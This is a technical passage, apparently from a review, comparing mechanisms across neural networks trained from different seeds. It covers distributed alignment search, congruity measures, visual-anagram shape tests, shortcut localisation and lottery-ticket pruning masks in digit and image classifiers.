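McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each seed. Before any rotation, the best matches between their features had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because in 512 dimensions the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random ones would have a cosine of less than 0.2. The features may match because the dictionaries started from the same values and kept much of them, in which case the similarity is little evidence about the networks.

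The bracket networks show that a pair can match at one level and not another. A rotation aligned their activity well, but their weights still differed after McCann searched for the best reordering, rescaling and rotation. When McCann used one seed to predict how much removing each of ten components would damage another, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69.

We shouldn't expect random rotations between digit classifiers, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. If a layer's activity before ReLU is (1, −1), ReLU turns it into (1, 0). If we rotate the activity by 90 degrees before applying ReLU, we get (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so this rotation isn't a symmetry of the network. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that single filters in image classifiers have partial counterparts across seeds.

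### Distributed alignment search

A rotation can also help locate a causal variable inside a single network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

1. Propose an algorithm for the task, with a named intermediate variable. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k.
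2. Start with some rotation Q of the layer's activity, and reserve k of the rotated coordinates for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a donor. Rotate both activity patterns, copy the donor's k coordinates into the base, rotate back and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the network's output with the output of the algorithm when its variable takes the donor's value. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the errors, without changing the network.
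5. Score the final rotation by its interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree.

If D is a matrix that keeps the reserved coordinates and deletes the others, the activity after the swap is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_donor]

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-unit network that reports whether both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

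Suppose the base is (0, 1), the donor is (1, 1) and the proposed variable is the first input. Moving the donor's value into the base should change the answer from "false" to "true". Swapping h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false", and an experimenter who tested single units would miss the variable. But the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. After rotating back, the first coordinate is the first input, and swapping it gives a total of 1.88 and the answer "true".

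Geiger and colleagues then trained a network on a harder task, which was to report whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first checks each pair separately scored 1.00 in the first layer. The best search over groups of whole units reached 0.60. An alternative algorithm that stores the first object scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to fit the rotation.

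A variable found in a network may be made up of simpler ones. In a language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as the fact that a dog is a mammal, but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Similarly, two digit classifiers could both pass a test for "closed loop" even if one represents the loop itself and the other represents only the strokes that form it.

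The experimenter also has to find a suitable k by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation.

### Moving a variable from one network to another

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended the method to pairs of networks. Each network gets its own rotation, and a swap can take its donor activity from either network. To insert activity from network A into network B, Grant computes

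h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A]

where each Q may also include an overall scale. Gradient descent adjusts both rotations using swaps in all four directions: A to B, B to A, and within each network. The swaps within a network push the reserved coordinates towards the activity that the network itself uses. Grant reports the score for the worst direction.

The networks in the main experiments learned to count. Each read 1 to 20 items and then a trigger, after which it had to produce one response per item. Grant trained all the networks to more than 99.99% accuracy. If network A has read five items and network B has read two, inserting A's count into B should make B respond as though it had read five.

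Two recurrent networks with different seeds could exchange their counts using only four of their 128 dimensions. This is direct evidence that a causal variable can recur across seeds, up to a rotation, but it comes from very few seeds and one simple variable.

Transfer between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, although both could do the task. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, whereas the transformer recomputes the count at each step from the earlier items, so overwriting one of the transformer's hidden states doesn't have the lasting effect it has in the recurrent network. Two standard correlation-based measures gave higher similarity between the hidden states than the transfers did. The failures show that the method can detect different algorithms in networks with the same behaviour, but they aren't evidence about seeds because the architectures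 differ.

Grant also compared recurrent networks trained on different counting tasks, such as giving the number of items modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search found a single number variable in each network, but the variables didn't transfer fully from one task to another, so two networks can both represent a number but represent it differently. In another comparison, the count transferred well to a variable for the number of steps left in an arithmetic problem, and less well to the running total.

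An older method, model stitching, fits a one-way map from A's activity to B's and replaces B's activity entirely. In Grant's comparison, it worked almost perfectly with a map of only two dimensions. Grant explains that the map can draw on activity that A itself ignores, and needs to find only one pattern in B that produces each answer. For digit classifiers, successful stitching would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It also takes more maps, since ten networks would need 90 one-way maps but only ten of Grant's rotations. (Grant fitted only two networks at a time, so whether ten rotations can be fitted together is untested.)

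### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Distributed alignment search requires the experimenter to propose an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid this requirement in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They use "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and "implementation" for any network that the interpretation correctly describes. They define two interpretations as equivalent if and only if all their implementations are equivalent, so any network that fits one description must fit the other. They specify a level of detail because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results.

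Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They identify the components of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then alter or remove some of these to make a variant. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original. They measure how well linear maps can turn one network's activity into another's, and check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If s counts how often this happens in n rounds, with two comparisons per round, then

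congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The congruity is 0 if a network is closer to its own variant in all 20 of them, 0.7 if it is closer in 13, and 1 if it is closer in ten, the number expected by chance.

The formula has a weakness, because s is also 10 if network A is always closer to its own variant and network B never is. That could happen if B's alterations greatly change its activity. An experimenter should therefore report the two counts separately.

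Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network. The measure therefore seems to reflect how different two algorithms are, at least for algorithms written by hand.

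Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Earlier researchers had found one circuit across GPT-2 sizes and a different one across Pythia sizes. Congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M was unusually close to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva couldn't explain these two exceptions.

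These results suggest that models of very different sizes can share an algorithm. They don't isolate the shared algorithm as the cause of the similarity, because the two families also differ in architecture and training data, and either could make activity more alike within a family. Sun and Toneva didn't compare seeds. Schiffman's matrices for the same task transferred between model families, though Pythia wasn't among them. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Schiffman compared only one link between two subspaces.

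### A flexible map can match almost anything

All these methods restrict the alignment map, usually to rotations or other linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require any restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without one, a perfect match exists between almost any network and any algorithm for its task.

The proof relies on the fact that an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table if every image produces a different pattern of activity in a layer. The map identifies the image from its pattern, finds the answer that the algorithm requires after the swap, and supplies a pattern that makes the network give this answer. The swap succeeds only because the map contains the algorithm.

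The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as digital images are, and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that for each answer, every layer has some activation pattern that leads to it, that the network has enough layers for the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions can fail. For example, a digit classifier that discards colour in its first layer loses information.

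The same applies to two networks, A and B. If A's activity identifies the image, an unrestricted map can look up B's activity for that image and insert it. Even a colour classifier could then be the donor for a shape classifier, if its activity still contained enough information to identify the digit.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps. They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, using a reversible nonlinear network as the map. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately had matched well in the first layer and badly in the third, but with the nonlinear map it matched almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even when the network being analyzed had random weights and couldn't do the task. On the name-completion task, they reached 100% with untrained Pythia models.

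However, the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% under all the maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. More importantly, a map fitted on one set of names failed on sentences with new names. A lookup table would fail in the same way, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some spurious matches. For the digits, an experimenter could fit the map on swaps among seven digits and test it on the other three.

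Allowing only linear maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps approached a perfect score only as training progressed, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have been doing part of the task. Geiger and colleagues found that even rotations could raise the score in untrained networks if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. The digit classifier's layer has 500 units, fewer than the 2,352 numbers in a coloured image, which should reduce that risk.

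General linear maps can also match the average activity for each of ten digits in almost any two accurate networks, just as they could match the symbols in Schiffman's Markov chain. Rotations are stricter because they preserve the relative distances between the ten averages. But they can be too strict, because no rotation can undo the rescaling of a single unit. Putting all units on a common scale first would avoid this false mismatch.

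Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing a map. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and otherwise some compromise between accuracy and complexity. For digit classifiers, the best safeguard is probably to try the same type of map on an untrained network. If it matches two shape classifiers at 95% but also matches a shape classifier with an untrained network at 90%, the 95% score is very little evidence that the two classifiers share a mechanism.

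### What each hypothesis predicts at each level

The table applies the three hypotheses to robust digit classifiers with the same behaviour.

| Level | Convergence | Contingency | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No match expected | No match expected | No match expected |
| Components | Most filters that affect the answer have counterparts, if the match extends this far | Few filters have counterparts | Core filters have counterparts and others don't, if the core consists of filters |
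| Subspace | One rotation aligns all the activity that affects the answer, if the match extends this far | No rotation aligns it well | A rotation aligns the core but not the rest |
| Causal variables | The same variables have the same effects | Variables or their effects differ | Some variables recur and others depend on the run |
| Algorithm | The variables combine in the same way | They combine in different ways | The core steps recur, with additional steps that vary |

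Two of the possible disputes need no experiment. Reordering neurons is enough to make the weights differ, so different weights alone don't support contingency. And if "classify by shape" counts as a full description of the algorithm, behavioural equivalence already guarantees that the networks share it, so this shared algorithm isn't evidence for convergence.

Under the convergence hypothesis, networks share the same variables and the same algorithm, so a failure to pair their filters wouldn't refute it. A failure to match the networks with a rotation wouldn't refute it either, if a slightly more flexible map worked on new images and failed on untrained networks. Contingency requires a difference in variables or algorithm that remains under any such reasonable map.

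If two classifiers both represent loops and strokes but combine them differently, that supports convergence for the variables but contingency for the algorithm. Schiffman's modular-addition networks are harder to judge because the answer depends on whether the choice of rotational mode counts as part of the algorithm. An experimenter has to settle such questions before testing the digit classifiers.

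## Whether shape-based prediction is one mechanism or several

A digit classifier that ignores colour could still use shape in several ways. It could rely on local edges, such as the sharp corner of a 7, on the digit's whole outline, or on the arrangement of its parts, such as whether the loop is above or below the tail, which is the main difference between a 9 and a 6. A network using any of these could label digits correctly when the colours are reshuffled, and its shape-bias score would be close to 100%.

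Convergence is less likely if networks can be robust through several kinds of shape processing. But contingency also requires that networks with the same architecture and training settings process shape differently when only the seed changes. There is good evidence that several kinds of shape processing are possible, but very little evidence on whether changing the seed alone changes which kind a network uses.

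### The same patches in two arrangements

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the arrangement of parts. They made each pair of images from one set of 16 square patches, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both images contain the same local textures and edges, so a network has to use the arrangement to recognise both animals.

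Doshi and colleagues made the images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. At each step, the model predicted how to make the image look more like a wolf, and how to make a copy with its patches shuffled look more like an elephant. The researchers undid the shuffle on the second prediction and added it to the first, so the patches gradually came to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

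The test covers nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

CSS = pairs with both images right / all pairs

Random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%. Scoring pairs instead of single images matters because a network that ignores arrangement gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it could get half of all the images right without getting both right in any pair.

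Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks, including those in the table. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches and uses attention to pass information between them.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.35% | 23.61% |
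| BagNet-33 | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| BagNet-17 | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet-9 | 41.38% | 2.78% |

SigLIP and the supervised ViT have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP recognised 56 of the 72 pairs and the supervised ViT only 17. The standard error of the lower score is about 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the scores correlated with the originals at 0.99. The networks with the highest scores were trained either to match images with text, like SigLIP, or to represent images without labels, like DINOv2.

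The BagNets are a control for the seams between shuffled patches. Each arrangement joins the patches along different edges, so a network might in principle recognise each animal from the seams. The BagNets' internal units take input only from windows of the image at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. If the seams were enough, the BagNets should have scored well above chance.

Networks can still pass the anagram test in more than one way. One network might represent relations between parts, such as ears above a muzzle. Another might compare each region of the image with a template of which features belong where, then add up the matches. Shuffling the patches disrupts both mechanisms. An experimenter could distinguish them by moving the intact animal across the canvas, which preserves the relations between its parts but disrupts the match with a fixed template.

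Some of Doshi and colleagues' results suggest that relations matter. They compared supervised vision transformers (ViT-B/16) that encoded the positions of image patches in different ways. The network in the table, which learned a code for each absolute position, scored 23.6%. A network that used relative positions scored 38.9%, and one that used rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the offset between two patches, scored 51.4%. Adding absolute positions to the rotary encoding left the score unchanged. However, differences in training could explain part of the gain, and the comparison provides no evidence about differences between seeds.

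### More shape bias without more use of arrangement

A network can score higher for shape bias in the cue-conflict test without relying more on arrangement. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods of raising shape bias: training on images with repainted textures, training on images altered to mislead the network, and keeping only the strongest activations. All three raised it considerably, but the configural score rose little or not at all. Across the 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other.

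The activation method comes from *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each filter in a convolutional network responds to every location in the image. Li and colleagues kept each filter's strongest responses and set the others to zero. Keeping the top 10% or 20% in AlexNet and VGG16, without retraining, raised shape bias to at least the level of the leading vision transformers of the time. This causal test suggests that the weaker responses had been biasing the networks towards texture.

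Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on two sets of ten ImageNet categories, with three runs per condition. They tested the networks on images repainted in an unrelated style. Keeping the top 20% of responses in one layer raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% on the first set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the second. Accuracy on ordinary images also rose slightly. Li and colleagues used the three runs to calculate error bars and didn't compare the networks' mechanisms across runs.

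In another condition, they replaced each filter's strongest responses with their average, which preserved where the filter responded strongly but not how strongly. On repainted images from the first set of categories, this network scored 56.8%, slightly more than the network that kept the full values. On the second set it scored 53.1%, barely better than the ordinary network. The locations of strong responses were therefore enough for the gain on the first set but not on the second. This suggests that even this single method may work differently on different images.

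Li and colleagues concluded that sparse activity tends to encode structure. Later results from Doshi and colleagues suggest a narrower reading, in which the strong responses encode edges and parts but not their arrangement. But the activity in their test may not have been sparse enough to settle the question. They list the settings for their sparse AlexNet and VGG-16 networks as 80%, 60% and 40%. If those are the fractions of activity kept, all are less sparse than the 10% and 20% that worked so well for Li and colleagues.

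The shape-bias score can also rise because texture has less influence. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images, leaving the object's shape unchanged, scores rose across the networks. Ordinary networks gained about as much from this change as from training on repainted images. In a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, the most influential pixels were often in small, texture-rich fragments of the object. Doshi and colleagues note that this agrees with findings by Wen and colleagues (2023), who include three of the four researchers behind the activation method.

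Their own version of the score partly corrects for this:

corrected shape bias = √(N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)) × √(N_shape / N_all)

where N_all is the number of test images. The ordinary score can't separate a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers from one with 80% and 20%, but their corrected scores are 25% and 80%. The correction separates good shape classifiers from poor ones, but it still doesn't reveal whether a good one uses edges, outlines or arrangement.

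### Where networks combine distant parts

Doshi and colleagues used attention masks to find out where DINOv2-B/14 combines information from distant parts of an image. The network divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, which are much smaller than the pieces of the anagrams. They applied the masks to one block of the network (one stage of attention and processing) at a time. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps on the grid, and in the other, only to patches farther away. The class token, which gathers information for the final answer, could attend to everything.

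Restricting attention to nearby patches sharply lowered the configural score, especially in the middle blocks, while restricting it to distant patches had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a much lower configural score, depended less on long-range attention. Doshi and colleagues concluded that interactions beyond two patches are both necessary and sufficient for the score.

The experiment is causal, since it changes a running network, but the two masks remove different amounts of attention. A patch can reach at most 13 of the 256 patches, including itself, in two horizontal or vertical steps. The nearby-only mask therefore removes about 95% of the connections between patches, and the distant-only mask about 5%. A fairer control would remove the same number of connections at random. The claim of sufficiency is also limited, because the other blocks could still use short-range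 attention while one block was masked.

Doshi and colleagues then removed long-range attention from all blocks up to a given point, or from all blocks after it, in four sizes of DINOv2. In every size, the middle blocks made the largest difference to the final class token. This is some evidence of a coarse common organisation, but two networks could both combine distant parts of an image halfway through and still combine them differently. The four networks also differ in size, so the experiment doesn't compare seeds.

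Such masks work only on networks with attention, so to include convolutional networks, Doshi and colleagues compared the activity that different images produced inside each network. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored 77.78% on the anagrams, images made of the same patches produced the most similar activity. Past the midpoint, activity became more similar for images of the same animal, and by the final layers shared patches no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67%, images with shared patches produced the most similar activity throughout the network. These results are correlational, but like the masking results, they suggest that networks differ in whether they ever represent more than local pieces.

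The small digit network has little room for a middle stage. Its 432,080 parameters match a design with filters 5 pixels wide and a step after each convolutional layer that halves the width of the output. If that is its design, each second-layer filter covers a window 14 pixels wide, half the width of the image, and only the 500-unit layer could combine strokes from opposite ends of a digit. Networks trained from two seeds could share all their useful filters but combine them differently in that layer, so a study that compared only the filters would miss the difference.

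### Neurons for the digit and neurons for the colour

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, looked for separate shape and colour neurons in a network trained on coloured digits. The images had two labels, one for digits 0 to 4 and one for digits 5 to 9. In training, 90% of the images with the first label were red and 90% of those with the second were green. After training, they froze all but the final layer and retrained that layer twice, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour. An L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of each weight, encouraged the new layer to use few neurons.

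Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three served the digit task and one served the colour task. Li, Gai and Zhang took this as support for their theory's assumption that a network contains separate subnetworks for the correct feature and the shortcut.

The penalty could have produced much of this division. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal, but one responds twice as strongly. Using the stronger neuron takes half the weight, so the penalty drives the other neuron's weight to zero. The three digit neurons may therefore be the strongest of many that carry shape information. The test also shows only what a new layer can read out, not what the original network used. Li, Gai and Zhang don't report ablating the four neurons or repeating the search with another seed.

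Li, Gai and Zhang also compared training on the whole dataset at each step with training on random batches of 128 images. Both networks reached 100% training accuracy, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06% on ordinary test images. The researchers then compared the images' gradients, which describe how changing the weights would affect the network's output for each image. The gradients still grouped the images by colour after full-dataset training, but grouped them by digit after batch training.

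This looks like similar behaviour with different mechanisms, but the accuracies don't rule out a difference in robustness. If colour agrees with the label on 90% of ordinary test images, all the errors could have fallen on the remaining 10%, where the two error rates would be 29% and 19%. An experimenter would have to test both networks on reshuffled colours before calling them equivalent.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, measured how selectively neurons respond to the correct feature. For each neuron, they found the class with the highest average activity and calculated

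selectivity = ρ(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the average activity for that class, b is the average for the other classes, and ρ is the share of the class's images that activate the neuron. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Suppose a neuron averages 2 on 7s and 0.5 on other digits, and responds to 80% of the 7s. Its selectivity is 0.8 × 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.48. On images with reshuffled colours, this measures selectivity for the digit. Grouping the same images by colour instead would measure selectivity for the shortcut.

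Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate on several datasets, including coloured digits whose colour predicted the label in all but 2.5% of training images. Higher learning rates made the networks more robust to the shortcut and their neurons more selective for the correct feature, until the rate was so high that training failed. The networks also kept more of their accuracy when whole neurons or filters were removed.

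They propose that higher learning rates quickly make a network more confident, which increases the loss from its mistakes on the exceptions. Suppose a classifier with two labels follows colour and scores the label that matches the colour k higher than the other. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−k)) when colour is right and ln(1 + e^k) when it is wrong. If 2.5% of images are exceptions, they contribute about 10% of the total loss when k = 1 and 95% when k = 5. The exceptions then dominate training and push the network away from colour. At a low learning rate, a network can keep its colour neurons and memorise the exceptions instead.

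This explanation is plausible, and in Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, robustness correlated very strongly with the highest share of the loss that the exceptions accounted for during training. But the selectivity measure isn't causal, and Leavitt and Morcos found that class-selective units can even harm performance. The measure also can't distinguish a neuron that detects the corner of a 7 from one that responds to the whole outline. Barsbey and colleagues averaged most results over at least three seeds but didn't compare neurons between seeds. Their networks trained at different learning rates also weren't behaviourally equivalent, because the learning rate changed robustness. An experiment comparing seeds should therefore fix the learning rate, and a low rate might leave more unused colour neurons.

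### Shortcuts spread across layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that shortcuts were not confined to a particular part of the network, although one might expect them to be if shape and colour had their own neurons in the last layer. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and others on images with a shortcut. They trained the blocks together, so that each could adapt to its neighbours, and measured errors on clean test images.

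Suppose the error rate is 10% when every block trains on clean images and 40% when every block trains with the shortcut, a difference of 30 percentage points. If training only the first block on clean images lowers the error from 40% to 28%, that block accounts for 12 of the 30 points, or 40%. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this the block's contribution to *encoding* the shortcut. In the opposite test, only the first block trains with the shortcut. If this raises the error from 10% to 13%, the block accounts for 3 of the 30 points, or 10%, by *forgetting* useful features.

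These tests used three datasets: CIFAR-10, with a digit from the matching class blended into the corner of each photograph; Waterbirds, where the background predicts the kind of bird; and CelebA, where hair colour and gender are correlated. The networks were VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and a small vision transformer.

No single block accounted for all the damage. Early blocks contributed more to encoding the shortcut, and later blocks contributed more to forgetting useful features. The blocks' separate contributions to encoding generally added up to more than 100%, which would happen if keeping any one of several blocks clean prevented the same errors. Their contributions to forgetting generally added up to less than 100%, as if some errors appeared only when several blocks had trained with the shortcut.

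The distribution of the shortcut also varied between datasets and architectures. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, these two factors explained 87.0% of the variance in where encoding occurred. The shortcut's frequency and the training rule explained 62.3% of the variance for forgetting. These results can't show how much the mechanism varies between seeds, because Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated each experiment five times to average out training noise and didn't compare the repeats' mechanisms. Starting from ImageNet weights also removes most of the differences in initial weights that seeds would normally produce.

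Their test is causal, but unlike an interchange intervention, it changes what each block learns from and then measures the effect on errors. This can locate the damage caused by a shortcut, but it can't identify the shape features that a robust network uses instead. Still, if networks tend to lose useful features in later layers, those layers are a sensible place to look for differences between robust networks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that later layers were less alike across seeds.

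### How far the evidence favours each hypothesis

The anagram results are evidence against the broad hypothesis that any two networks process shape in the same way if both classify objects well or both prefer shape to texture. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that networks differing only in seed process shape in the same way. The largest differences were between networks with different architectures, training data or training objectives, all of which stay fixed when only the seed changes. If these factors determine whether a network uses arrangement, different seeds should usually produce the same kind of shape processing.

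A demanding set of tests may also favour one kind over the others. Networks with higher configural scores relied more on the object and less on its background. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. Networks with higher configural scores were also more robust to noise. Contravariance would predict this if using arrangement were one of the few ways to pass many shifted tests at once. But the best networks also had different training objectives and often more training data, which could have improved all these scores separately.

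Reshuffling the colours still leaves edges, outlines and arrangement as possible cues, so networks trained from different seeds could rely on different ones. None of these studies tested whether they do, so contingency remains possible but has no direct support from them.

The most suggestive pattern for the shared-core hypothesis is that networks begin with local pieces and some later combine distant parts. Different seeds might share the early stage and vary in the later one. But the early stage would probably fail the specificity test, as in Kapoor and colleagues' networks. The three digit neurons that Li, Gai and Zhang found would be a better candidate for a core if they passed ablation tests and had counterparts in other seeds.

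The anagrams also affect which networks count as behaviourally equivalent. SigLIP and the supervised ViT might look equivalent on ordinary photographs but clearly differ on the anagrams. Two digit classifiers might likewise agree on reshuffled colours but disagree on digits with broken outlines, new positions or rearranged pieces. Such disagreements would reveal different kinds of shape processing but also disqualify the pair as a test of the three hypotheses. A fair test needs networks that agree on these images too, and a difference between their mechanisms would then be much stronger evidence for contingency.

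## What a pruning mask does to a mechanism

Two equally robust digit classifiers can differ in their pruning masks as well as their seeds. If a pruned classifier ignores colour and relies on shape, the mask may have revealed a mechanism that the full network already had, by removing a colour signal that outweighed it. It may have redirected later training towards a mechanism that the full network wouldn't have learned. Or the choice of mask may itself have created the mechanism from weights that didn't implement it before.

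If two masks make one trained network follow shape in two different ways, the result is evidence that the network already contained both mechanisms, provided that masks reveal mechanisms rather than create them. Otherwise, it is mostly evidence about how the experimenter chose the masks.

### Three procedures called pruning

| Procedure | Weights at the time of masking | Later training | Where the final mechanism could come from |
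|---|---|---|---|
| Masking before training | Random | One full run | Training within the mask, or the choice of mask |
| Masking a trained network | Trained | None | The trained network, or the choice of mask |
| Repeated pruning with retraining | Trained, then often reset | One run after each round | The trained network, the choice of mask, or any of the retraining runs |

A random mask chosen before training contains no information about digits, so it can only redirect training. Masking a trained network without retraining can't redirect training, because the remaining weights don't change afterward. With repeated pruning, all three possibilities remain open.

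### Iterative magnitude pruning

Repeated pruning is usually iterative magnitude pruning, which Frankle and Carbin (2019) used to find lottery tickets. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) breaks the method into steps.

1. Give the network random initial weights and start with a mask of ones.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the surviving weights in each layer by absolute size.
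4. Set the mask to zero for the smallest, for example 20% of those that remain. These weights stay at zero from then on.
5. Rewind the others, which means resetting each one to its initial value.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the mask is sparse enough. Train the surviving weights one last time.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves a density of 0.8ⁿ after n rounds, or 0.107 after ten. Producing a digit classifier with a density of about 0.1 therefore takes eleven training runs.

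In larger networks, rewinding to the initial values in step 5 often fails, so researchers rewind to values from early in training instead. Others skip the rewinding and fine-tune the trained weights, which can carry a trained mechanism over directly. Rewinding to an early point in training keeps only the first part of the training trajectory, but that part may still matter a lot if networks settle into a low-loss region early, as the forked runs of Frankle and colleagues suggest.

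Even after full rewinding, the mask retains information from the earlier runs. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning. They propose that weights with small final values had mostly been moving towards zero during training. If a weight shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 in training, for example, the mask sets it to 0, which moves it further in the same direction. A weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.30 is kept and goes back to 0.05. Masking therefore keeps part of what training did, and they describe it as a form of training.

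They also found that the pruned networks trained poorly when the surviving weights were given new random values. If each weight kept its original sign, the networks trained about as well as with the original values, even when all the weights in a layer had the same absolute size. So a lottery ticket consists of a mask and a set of signs. If the first run relied on colour, both the mask and the signs could push the next run towards relying on colour too.

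### Different masks, equal accuracy

In 2020, two groups showed that a network has no single winning mask. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, trained small convolutional networks and a ResNet18 on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran the whole pruning procedure five times from each of five sets of initial weights, varying the order of the images. The resulting networks had similar accuracy, but their masks overlapped about as much as random masks would.

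The chance level is easy to work out. Suppose two random masks each keep a fraction d of n weights. They share d²n weights on average, and together they cover 2dn − d²n. The expected intersection over union (weights in both masks divided by weights in either) is therefore about

d²n / (2dn − d²n) = d / (2 − d)

At d = 0.1, the overlap expected by chance is 0.053. Two such masks on the small digit network would share about 4,321 weights. Grosse and Backes give chance levels of around 10% for masks that keep a fifth of the weights and 5% for masks that keep a tenth, consistent with the formula. When they held part of the randomness in training fixed, the overlap rose above chance. Masks therefore depend on the training trajectory, even when the initial weights are the same.

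In *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, Paganini and Forde (2020) started with identically initialized copies of a network and pruned them by different methods, which ranked individual weights or whole units by different measures of size. Several methods produced subnetworks with similar accuracy but "little to no overlap".

With about 99% of the weights removed, Paganini and Forde's masks for two different image datasets still shared 6–10% of the weights they kept, compared with 1% for random masks over the whole network. They describe the shared weights as a backbone, but 1% is too low a baseline because they pruned all layers together. This leaves small layers almost intact and raises the overlap expected by chance, so the chance level has to be calculated layer by layer. Suppose two masks each keep 1,000 of 100,000 weights, and 300 of those are in a layer of only 500. Random choice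 within each part of the network gives 300² / 500 = 180 shared weights in the small layer and about 5 elsewhere, so 18.5% of the kept weights match without any common structure.

They also intersected the masks from five datasets and trained the surviving weights. The resulting subnetwork was about as accurate as ordinary lottery tickets of similar density. A causal core in the strict sense would have to work without retraining, so this result doesn't establish that the intersection is one. A subnetwork that can learn a task needn't contain the mechanism that any of the original networks used.

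### Why low overlap is weak evidence

Masks, like weights, can differ merely because the filters are in a different order. Grosse and Backes answered this objection by arguing that renumbered copies of one network would give exactly the same outputs, which no two of their networks did. This rules out exact copies, but two training runs will almost never match exactly, whatever their mechanisms, so the test can't distinguish different mechanisms from the same mechanism with slightly different numbers.

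Redundancy can produce chance-level overlap even without renumbering. Suppose every step of a computation can use any one of ten interchangeable weights, and each pruning run keeps one of the ten at random. The masks then have a density of 0.1, and two of them share on average a tenth of the weights they keep. Their intersection over union is about 0.053, exactly the chance level, although both networks carry out the same steps in the same way. Pruning methods that rank units by a scale-dependent quantity also create false differences, as the rescaling test in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* showed.

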